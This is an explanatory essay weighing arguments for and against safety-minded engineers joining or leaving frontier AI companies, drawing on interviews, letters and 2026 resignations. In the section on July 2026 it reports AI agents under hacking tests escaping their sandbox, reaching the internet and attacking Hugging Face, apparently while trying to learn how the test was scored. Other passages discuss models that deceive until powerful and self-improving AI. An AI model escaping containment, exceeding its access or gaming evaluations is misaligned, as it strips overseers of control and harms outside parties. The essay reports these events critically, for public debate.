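An insider's influence is worth more if the company can do a lot of good. Karnofsky has listed ways a company could do good, and he has stronger ties to AI companies than anyone else in this debate. Fortune (2025) reported that he once sat on OpenAI's board and that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models.

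In 2023, before he joined, he wanted companies to put their best people on alignment research, invest heavily in security and commit to safety standards. He also wanted them to avoid hype and decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models. He thought they should warn employees and investors that some decisions might cost them money, and set up boards capable of making those decisions. But he also thought they had to succeed commercially, or nothing they did would matter much. When a company claimed to be acting for humanity's benefit, he asked whether wanting to make money could have justified the same decision, and an applicant can ask the same question about a safety team.

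By 2025 he was more hopeful about combining safety with commercial success. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he describes three ways in which a competitive company can reduce risk:

- It can invent safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for its rivals to copy.
- It can earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so that rivals have to become more responsible to compete for staff.
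- It can tell the world what its models do in tests and in ordinary use, whatever its rivals do.

There is some evidence that one company's safety policies can influence its competitors. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. But copying a framework is much easier than following it when a profitable product is at stake.

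Karnofsky's model for safety measures that burden companies little is a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to persuade food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Companies agreed quickly because the change cost them little, and he estimates that they have kept perhaps half or more of their promises. Outside campaigners won those promises, however, so the example supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports taking a job. An insider's advantage would lie in finding out which safety measures would burden a company little. Karnofsky says that getting the risk really low will require government rules.

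He says that he isn't neutral, and that a nonprofit's main asset is its independence, which he couldn't offer because of his marriage. A graduate without such ties would give up some independence by joining a company. Government bodies and outside evaluators value that independence, and 80,000 Hours warns that some of them may hesitate to hire a former company employee, especially one who still owns shares.

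Karnofsky doesn't think everyone who cares about safety should work at Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Karnofsky named 39 projects he would like to see and thinks outside groups can do just as much good. Karnofsky thinks the field needs lawyers, security specialists and operations staff as well as researchers. Since estimates of impact are so uncertain, he suggests choosing work largely by personal fit. He believes that if everyone who shares his worries left the companies, progress would slow only a little.

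### How a junior employee can have influence

Neel Nanda, an early Anthropic employee, leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that joining a company out of concern for safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan.

One plan is to become a technical adviser whom senior people trust. Nanda says this requires a reputation for good judgement, including a willingness to say when an alarm is false, because otherwise nobody will listen when something is wrong. He gives much of the credit for DeepMind's safer decisions to his manager, Shah, who works this way. This role takes a lot of time away from research, and a recruit can't expect to do it immediately.

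According to Nanda, a few senior people at DeepMind deal with the rest of the company on safety, and most others who improve safety there supply them with evidence and working code. An executive is much more likely to accept a finished change than to lend busy engineers to an idea. Nanda's colleagues have also set up a small engineering team to speed up safety research, and he says a good engineer can help there without knowing much about AI research. This supporting role is probably the most realistic case for a young engineer to join, because it requires only a capable senior ally and enough skill to be useful.

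Many safety improvements meet no opposition but don't happen until someone takes them on. Nanda's explanation is that employees are busy and nobody has the job of finding every missed opportunity. He once assumed that a company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything that wasn't, which would leave idealistic newcomers little to add. He now thinks this assumption is badly wrong.

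Nanda is less encouraging about influencing major decisions. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, told the same interviewer that many technical people join companies hoping to do so but lack the time and political skills. He sees some truth in that.

### If outsiders had the same access

The case for joining gets weaker as outsiders gain access to models and information. If the inside view is worth only 2.5 months to a well-connected researcher, better disclosure could remove much of that advantage. Shlegeris notes that California's law SB-53 already requires companies to report to a state office every three months on risks from models they use internally. He thinks somewhat stronger rules could give him part of the information he wants, but full openness would take political will that doesn't exist.

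An engineer can have access to a company's information without having influence over what the company does with it. Nanda thinks his team is much better placed than any outsider to persuade Google to adopt a safety technique, because it knows what the product teams worry about and can test and build the technique itself. Outsiders can narrow this gap by talking to company staff throughout their projects instead of arriving with a finished paper, and he praises METR and Redwood for doing so. Graduates may therefore lose little by staying outside if their work, such as independent testing or advice to governments, doesn't depend on one company adopting it.

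### Where safety staff are already common

One more person also matters less where many people already do the same work. Shlegeris says his argument about ten employees doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people will try to put reasonable safety measures in place anyway. He still sees a case for working there on research that other companies can use. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may be taking too much of the field's talent, but joined anyway because he thought his particular job was better there.

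Suppose that each doubling of a safety team adds the same benefit. One more person enlarges a careless company's team of ten by 10%, but enlarges the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic by less than 1%. The recruit would add about 12 times as much benefit at the careless company. That advantage disappears if the share of safety work that the careless company acts on is less than a twelfth of Anthropic's share, which is quite possible.

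The companies with the fewest safety staff are also the hardest places for a beginner to help. Nanda wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but to the companies less interested in safety he would send only people who have experience of getting things done in organisations, can work happily with people they disagree with on important questions, and can hold on to their own views when nobody around them shares them. Nanda says he finds this last part hard himself, and that anyone who isn't better at it than him probably shouldn't go.

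## The case for refusing the job or leaving it

Nanda worries about whether safety staff can keep their own views at a company where nobody shares them. People who advise against these jobs altogether share this worry. They also think the work does harm, and some think it is wrong to help with a reckless project even if it would go ahead in the same way without their help. An engineer can accept one of these objections and reject the others. For example, they might refuse on grounds of conscience even if they expect to have no effect on the pace of AI development. Or they might see nothing wrong with the job but doubt that they would think clearly about it after three years on a large salary.

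### Bengio's letter

Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October 2026 to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues that the heads of the AI companies now describe the danger in much the same words as he does, but carry on because of shareholders, profits and the race they believe they are in. He thinks safety teams can't make up for this, because they aren't slowing the race enough and their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time either, so he appeals to the employees and tells those who truly put safety first to leave.

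He says he isn't judging people who stay, and he concedes that they have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he asks them to reflect honestly on what they are part of. In a later interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that even people who work on AI safety at these companies "in some ways, are contributing" to a dangerous race.

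Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He tells his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives the sum as 300 million Canadian dollars. He was warning about AI well before he had anyone to recruit, so the letter probably reflects what he believes. But people who run a research organisation tend to overrate it, and Bengio makes a similar criticism of the AI companies when he says each claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. A recruit to LawZero would be betting that its method works and will be ready in time.

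His concession about resources is significant. Anthropic may have spent as much as $540 million on computing for safety research in the first half of 2026, more than twice what the two governments have promised LawZero. A researcher whose experiments need the newest models would give up much more by leaving than someone who works on policy or theory.

### The harm the work might do

Joe Rogero bases his advice to software engineers mostly on consequences, since he thinks no company is on track to make superhuman AI safe. Engineers often tell him that they would do only safety research. He replies that most safety work at these companies gives the companies a reason to keep building larger models and doesn't address the hardest problems.

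Rogero also doubts that a safety-minded recruit could steer the company. The recruit would have to reach a position of influence without adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests, and survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people already tried this at OpenAI and lost.

Some engineers want the job for the experience. Rogero found this reason convincing until a colleague pointed out how hard it is to get hired. He now says that anyone who can get a research job at a frontier company can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that the companies' chaotic teams offer little mentoring. His argument is more persuasive for experienced researchers than for graduates on a programme like OpenAI's Emerging Talent, who may have far fewer offers from small nonprofits.

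Other engineers hope to sound the alarm if they see something terrible. Rogero accepts that somebody should be in a position to do this, but he expects companies to keep their most alarming information among senior staff. An employee can usually raise the alarm only once, because managers will then move them away from sensitive work. And there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders, so a careful employee could wait too long. Rogero would rather see engineers in policy and technical governance, or at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood.

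Remmelt Ellen, who wants the public to restrict AI companies, thinks that even sincere safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind does more harm than good. One reason he gives in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* is "safety-washing". Visible safety work helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. If this is right, an excellent safety researcher lends the company more credibility than a mediocre one, and Ellen accepts this, saying he would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs.

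Ellen has made the same complaint about 80,000 Hours, whose job board described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The listings included jobs in IT support and prompt engineering at AI companies. The group removed one listing that he had flagged as capabilities work but otherwise disagreed, replying that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some readers.

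Holden Karnofsky counts a company's reputation for responsibility as a benefit, because rivals then have to behave better to compete for staff. Whether the reputation helps or harms probably depends on where the recruits would have gone otherwise. The world may be better off if they would have joined a less careful company, but if they would have worked on safety elsewhere or outside AI, the reputation has added people to the race to build AI. A graduate with an offer can at least say where they would go otherwise.

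Ellen also warns that managers can order safety researchers to do work they didn't join to do. He had heard that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing its Gemini model for launch, but he heard this third-hand and said he couldn't confirm it. Pressure can also move staff in the opposite direction, as it did in 2026 when Anthropic moved product engineers to security and reliability.

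### Taking part

Suppose the runner-up for a job is just as good as the person who gets it, so that refusing the job changes nothing. Many people would still think it wrong to take part in something reckless, just as a getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the gang had another driver.

Bengio appeals to this idea when he asks employees whether they want "to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink". Holly Elmore, who campaigns against training ever larger AI models, is much harsher. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she tells employees that they are probably "just a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". When a reader asked what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left at once, she answered that almost nothing would change at the companies. She expects the benefit to come from people who neither work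 for the companies nor hope to, because they could say plainly that it is wrong to train bigger models before anyone knows they will be safe.

An argument from complicity doesn't require guessing who would replace an engineer who refused the job or left it. It still depends on the size of the danger, because there is nothing wrong with helping a harmless project. It also needs some limit, since the engineer who keeps a training run going contributes to the project, but so do the researcher who looks for the model's faults, the company's accountant, and the customer who pays for the chatbot. Most people would put more blame on someone who contributes knowingly and directly to the dangerous part. By that standard, a pretraining job is hard to defend for anyone who thinks the next models could be catastrophic, while a job testing models for dangerous abilities is much easier.

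One of Elmore's critics thought it useful for employees to consider whether they might be henchmen, because doing so could help them notice things they would otherwise miss. But the critic objected to her treating the henchman label as the deep truth about their situation.

### The people who left in 2026

Several employees acted on arguments like these in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, resigned in February and hoped to study poetry. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

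Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He left the industry in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his resignation post, in which he said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. The post drew more than 115 million views and fed a wider debate about slowing AI development.

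That view count comes from Axios' *Scoop*, in which Coxon also says he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. He was warning about the company's incentives and didn't claim to expose misconduct.

Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team in August for METR. He had enjoyed the work, and he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training and whether researchers are on track to solve it.

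Bilal Chughtai, who also did safety and alignment research at DeepMind, announced his resignation two days after Engels did. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he feared humanity might be running out of time and wanted companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open. He planned to help more people work on preventing a catastrophe.

When Coxon left, capabilities research lost an engineer. Sharma, Engels and Chughtai all did safety work, so the case for their leaving has to be different. Engels still does safety research, and Chughtai meant to bring more people into the field. Both left because they judged that safety work would be more useful elsewhere.

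David Robinson's reasons were more practical. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches and resigned in the autumn after three and a half years. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that extinction was not Robinson's main concern. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wants the companies to hire such people, and he wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". thezvi also agrees with it, but thinks even the careful culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence.

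Some people who stayed were just as alarmed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed in response to Coxon's post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, a figure that The Indian Express mistakenly credited to Coxon. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces his post, in which the closest he came to giving a reason for staying was that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

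Hubinger and Coxon therefore agreed on how bad things were but made opposite choices, so an employee can't decide what to do based on worry alone. Their jobs may explain part of the difference, because Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer and Coxon's made them more capable. But Engels and Chughtai left jobs much more like Hubinger's.

### What the job does to a person's judgement

In 2016 Elmore favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI because the organisation was small and its culture could still be influenced. She changed her mind after ChatGPT showed how much the product was worth. She now thinks that one recruit can't influence a thousand-person company with duties to investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

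A sympathetic reader added that people underestimate how much money and prestige influence them and overestimate how much they influence others. Nearly everyone at a company may think they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, but they can't all be right. Another reader said the employees they knew did not seem corrupted. This is hard to interpret, because people whose views have drifted usually feel they have just learned more.

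Bengio says he drifted in this way himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. He was a university professor at the time, with no salary from OpenAI or shares in Anthropic. Love of the work was enough to cause the drift, so moving to a nonprofit wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Shaya Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how beliefs shift at a frontier company. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

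Zarkesh thinks the trouble starts with a sincere belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals. That belief seems to create a moral case for keeping Anthropic ahead, which makes each compromise that keeps it ahead easier to justify. He says Anthropic was first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

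The same belief gives employees a motive to think badly of competitors. Zarkesh argues that if OpenAI turned out to be nearly as responsible as Anthropic, Anthropic's part in the race would be much harder to defend on safety grounds. He found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. He says he didn't recognise the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

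His new surroundings may have biased him too. Over three months he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Anyone who has quit a good job also has a reason to believe quitting was right. But Coxon noticed something similar at Anthropic. He told Axios that it sometimes felt as though there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Employees could check themselves by asking whether they have become more cynical about rivals since joining, and what evidence changed their minds.

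Zarkesh credits Anthropic, his old employer, with publishing valuable alignment research, bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving capabilities researchers to safety. He thinks it could still do great good if its staff question some of the beliefs that brought it this far.

One of Elmore's readers suggested precautions for people who take a job anyway. They could save much of their salary, keep friends outside the company, and plan how to check whether the job was changing their views. They could also say publicly which events would make them reconsider and which would make them quit. A public promise is harder to reinterpret than a private one, though an employer might not welcome it.

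### Shares and silence

Shares can make quitting expensive just when an employee has the best reason to leave. Suppose a graduate receives shares worth $400,000 that vest in equal parts over four years. Leaving after one year would mean giving up $300,000 in unvested shares, or $900,000 if the company's value had tripled by then. A company's value may well jump when its models suddenly improve, which is also when a worried employee might want to reconsider staying.

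Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees' first shares vest only after six, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up the company for money. He told Axios that he still has equity in OpenAI, so he had something to lose by criticising that company as well. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed them in Vox. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

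Elmore thinks people keep quiet not only because of contracts but also because they hope to work at an AI company one day, have friends at one, or assume those friends know best. She considers this silence the worst effect of the jobs.

When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout." The introduction to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, is kinder to Carlsmith, whose reasoning the interviewer had found anguished. Carlsmith had already said that his equity might distort his judgement. That disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust him, but it doesn't help him think more clearly about whether to stay. For that he would have to refuse the shares or promise to give them away. Elmore thinks even a small private investment in an AI company is hazardous because it ties the investor's success to the company's.

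Some employees give much of their pay to charity. One reader of Elmore's post estimated that quitting could cut a person's donations by $100,000 a year. She replied that such people could earn comparable salaries elsewhere, and that she wasn't sure how many AI employees donate at all.

CBS News reports that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires. Those who can sell their shares have much less financial reason to stay. Bengio told CBS that anyone there who cares about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. Leaving is harder for recent graduates, because most of their shares will not have vested.

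### If the worried people leave

Quitting could make a company worse. A reader told Ellen that someone less skilled and less concerned would fill the job, and that the company would still advertise its safety work almost as effectively. People who work together tend to develop similar beliefs, so a company with fewer employees who fear a catastrophe would take the possibility less seriously. The reader even wanted worried engineers to take capabilities jobs, because colleagues can dismiss a warning from the safety department more easily than one from an engineer who builds the models.

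When asked a similar question, Ellen answered that treating this only as an individual decision can be limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the companies, many people would learn at once that something was wrong. That could work, but the groups would have to agree, and a graduate with a job offer can't arrange that. Elmore doesn't think worried employees achieve anything inside the companies, so she sees little to lose if they refuse jobs there or leave.

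The evidence on that point is mixed. OpenAI employees have won commitments from the company about its political activities. But Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules for handling dangerous models, had more formal influence than most safety staff ever will, and he still concluded that the company's culture was not nearly careful enough.

Departures may also help the people who stay. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit publicly. He thinks companies fear that their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A complaint from someone who might leave carries more weight if others have already left.

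Engineers who leave lose access to unreleased models, internal discussions and large amounts of computing power. Their inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly, if Buck Shlegeris is right that it gives only a few months' head start. Some outside jobs restore some of this access. METR, where Engels went, led an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. With Redwood Research, it analysed more than 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, according to The Indian Express. But an outside group usually needs a company's permission to see such material.

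A graduate who turns down an offer loses no access they already had, but few people will hear about the refusal. Coxon found an audience because he had worked at Anthropic, even though he stayed only four months and revealed no great secret. This counts against Rogero's view that only senior employees can usefully raise the alarm. But the hope of a similar audience is a poor reason to take a job, because hardly any resignation attracts that much attention. And if Elmore is right about how these companies change people, someone who joins planning to quit publicly may no longer want to when the time comes.

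## The case for taking the job without giving safety special priority

An engineer who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to join a company to prevent one or to quit to avoid causing one. Other engineers take the danger seriously but think the benefits of faster progress outweigh it, or that ordinary engineering can handle it. Some of the industry's harshest critics object to putting catastrophic risk first because they think it distracts from harm AI is already doing. These groups disagree about almost everything else, and some of their best-known members would tell a graduate to turn the job down.

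### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the leading companies are building the wrong kind of AI. Brown University (2026) reports that he sees large language models, which learn mainly from huge amounts of text, as essentially a dead end. He wants AI to learn a "world model" that predicts the results of an action, so that it can plan by comparing possible actions. He thinks this requires video and other data from the physical world. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he estimates that a child's visual cortex receives about as much data in four years as all the public text on the internet contains.

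If LeCun is right, language models will stall before they can threaten humanity. But he is trying to build something more capable himself. He left Meta after it focused on catching up in language models, and his company, AMI Labs, works on world models. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he wants AI to be "controllable and safe by design", whereas developers make language models safer by adjusting them after the main training. Nobody has yet shown that safety by design would work for a system that plans much better than today's models, and a mistake in such a system could do more damage.

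LeCun advises researchers, "Don't Work on LLMs". A graduate who followed it would turn down most jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity did, but over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Companies have to turn a new model into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

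Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took better measurements. They are optimistic mainly because people give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would redesign it long before they let it run a factory. But a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying.

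The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, treats misuse separately and stresses that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. It argues for strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids rather than restricting new models, because other developers can match the best models within months.

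Bengio had already answered many arguments of this kind in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He wrote that anyone who wants others to stop worrying needs very strong evidence, since nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as intended. He also cited a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He conceded that such estimates aren't enough to decide policy, but thought 5% was far too high to dismiss.

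### What the agents did in July

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the agents found flaws in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's networks. No human knew or approved, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during testing, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

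These events are awkward for LeCun because agents built on language models completed a complicated attack without human help. A system can evidently do serious damage without matching people at everything, even if he is right that such models will never match human intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a gap. They expected harm to come mainly from deployed systems, after those systems had passed easier tests. In July the harm happened during a test, before slow adoption had begun to offer any protection.

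The agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch them off, and no one showed that they wanted power for its own sake. After the incidents, both companies paused some evaluations and added safeguards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to respond to a misbehaving system. The investigation also had limits. Platformer reports that three outside researchers spent six days on it. Their AI tools for reading the records repeatedly left out evidence and sounded too confident, and some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

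Sceptics used to say that disaster stories relied on AI "magically" acquiring abilities or resources. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that companies later found billions of dollars' worth of computing power by ordinary means. His point is fair, but it shows only that some doubts were wrong, not that the next step in those stories will happen too.

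### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic that is relevant to the claim that change will be slow. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

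Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2. AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3 and AI's share of the increase were the same, AI would add just 0.24.

Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic had commissioned the study and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to its enormous spending on compute. METR rejected that explanation, but outsiders can't check all of its reasons.

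Even if AI speeds up its own development, the acceleration might still fade. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement in AI leads to further improvements a fifth as large. One unit of progress then produces another 0.2, then 0.04, and the total levels off at 1.25. The process keeps going only if each round is at least as large as the last, which would take a loop five times as strong. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

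Narayanan made a related argument that month. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, he says, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between clearly defined tasks, whereas METR measured progress mainly on the tasks themselves. But he concedes that full recursive self-improvement is where human control could break down, and he wants regulators to focus on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that it would be dangerous but disagrees about how close it is, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away.

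Narayanan's career advice follows from his forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he tells researchers to build judgement, taste and skills that complement AI instead of rushing to get rich before AI replaces them. A graduate who agrees could take a job at a frontier company if it teaches those skills. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of monitoring and controlling AI, so even on their view, a graduate has good career reasons to learn much of what the companies call safety work.

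### Warnings without details

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew new criticism from sceptics. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had named no project to stop, published no documents and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that such general warnings would lead to "terrible policy".

Coxon's post lacks detail, which is a good reason not to treat it as evidence. This matters less for his argument about the companies' incentives, which are visible without leaked emails. Forlini herself thought the post had some value because it might make it easier for other researchers to speak, even if they can't prove everything.

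More senior people have issued similar warnings. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

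"Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun said in May, according to Fortune (2026), because they have an interest in making their products sound powerful. He was talking about predictions of mass unemployment, but the same suspicion could apply to predictions of extinction. Investors have put $650 million into one start-up that is trying to build self-improving AI, so a warning about the technology can also advertise it. Calls to slow down are harder to explain as marketing. Still, what agents did in July is better evidence than anything an executive or a former employee says about the future.

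### The lives that delay could cost

Another group accepts that AI could be dangerous but thinks slowing it down would be worse. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that any slowdown in AI will cost lives. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Ball warns in an essay for Hyperdimensional that fear of self-improving AI could lead governments to ban progress in biomedicine. He still thinks people should keep real control over AI development and that the law should require it.

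This argument depends on how much delay would lower the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.25% chance of extinction. By this rough calculation, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point, even if future generations don't count.

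For someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, the delay is worthwhile even if it removes only a small part of the risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1% should oppose the delay, as should someone who thinks the risk is high but that waiting a year would not reduce it. The second view is probably the best case against delay. Bengio answers that researchers would use the time to learn how to control AI, and that it is worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later to avoid a large chance of everyone dying.

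Narayanan and Kapoor's work also weakens the argument. New drugs still need trials on people, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly, so getting a better model a month earlier doesn't mean getting a cure a month earlier. The 2026 results that Rodriguez describes include AI's help with a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, but mathematicians can check a proof without running trials on patients.

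A graduate who wants to save lives through faster progress might therefore consider jobs outside pretraining. If trials and adoption cause most of the delay, an engineer at a hospital or drug company could do more good than one who shortens a training run.

### The rivalry with China

Some people also argue on national security grounds that moving faster reduces danger. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, so the democracies had to stay ahead of China. He added that a comfortable lead would give them time to be careful. They could spend six months on safety and stay in front if they were two years ahead, but not if they were only two months ahead.

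Bengio thinks AI could help autocrats stay in power, and he calls the choice a tragic dilemma. But he argues that an AI outside human control could harm people in any country, so each country has a reason to help prevent the others' mistakes. He also thinks rich countries can afford both safety and capabilities research if they start early enough. A treaty would require a way to check for cheating, and he suggests controls built into advanced chips, which few companies can make.

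The argument for speed also assumes that extra progress creates a lasting lead. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that rivals catch up within months, the United States gets little safety margin from moving faster. But it would also lose its lead quickly if it stopped, so their estimate doesn't settle the matter. Senator Mark Warner takes a middle position. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, he says America must win the race but rejects winning it with "no guardrails at all".

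OpenAI lost control of its agents' behaviour in the July attack, and no foreign government was involved. A country could likewise win the race to build such systems and then fail to control them.

A graduate who wants democracies to stay ahead in AI has at least as much reason to work on security as on capabilities research, because a foreign spy who steals a model also gets every improvement engineers have made to it. The graduate should ask how well a company protects its models before helping it build stronger ones.

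### Safety as part of ordinary engineering

Many engineers think of safety as part of building a good product. OpenAI made a version of this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which recommended releasing gradually more powerful systems so that the company could learn from mistakes and society could adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor list familiar methods that engineers can use, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making it stop when something goes wrong, and keeping its actions reversible where possible.

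Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where they believe safety helped decide which companies succeeded. They describe Waymo as the most cautious of four companies and the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, and regulators revoked its licence. Uber, with an even worse safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a product than a crash to a car.

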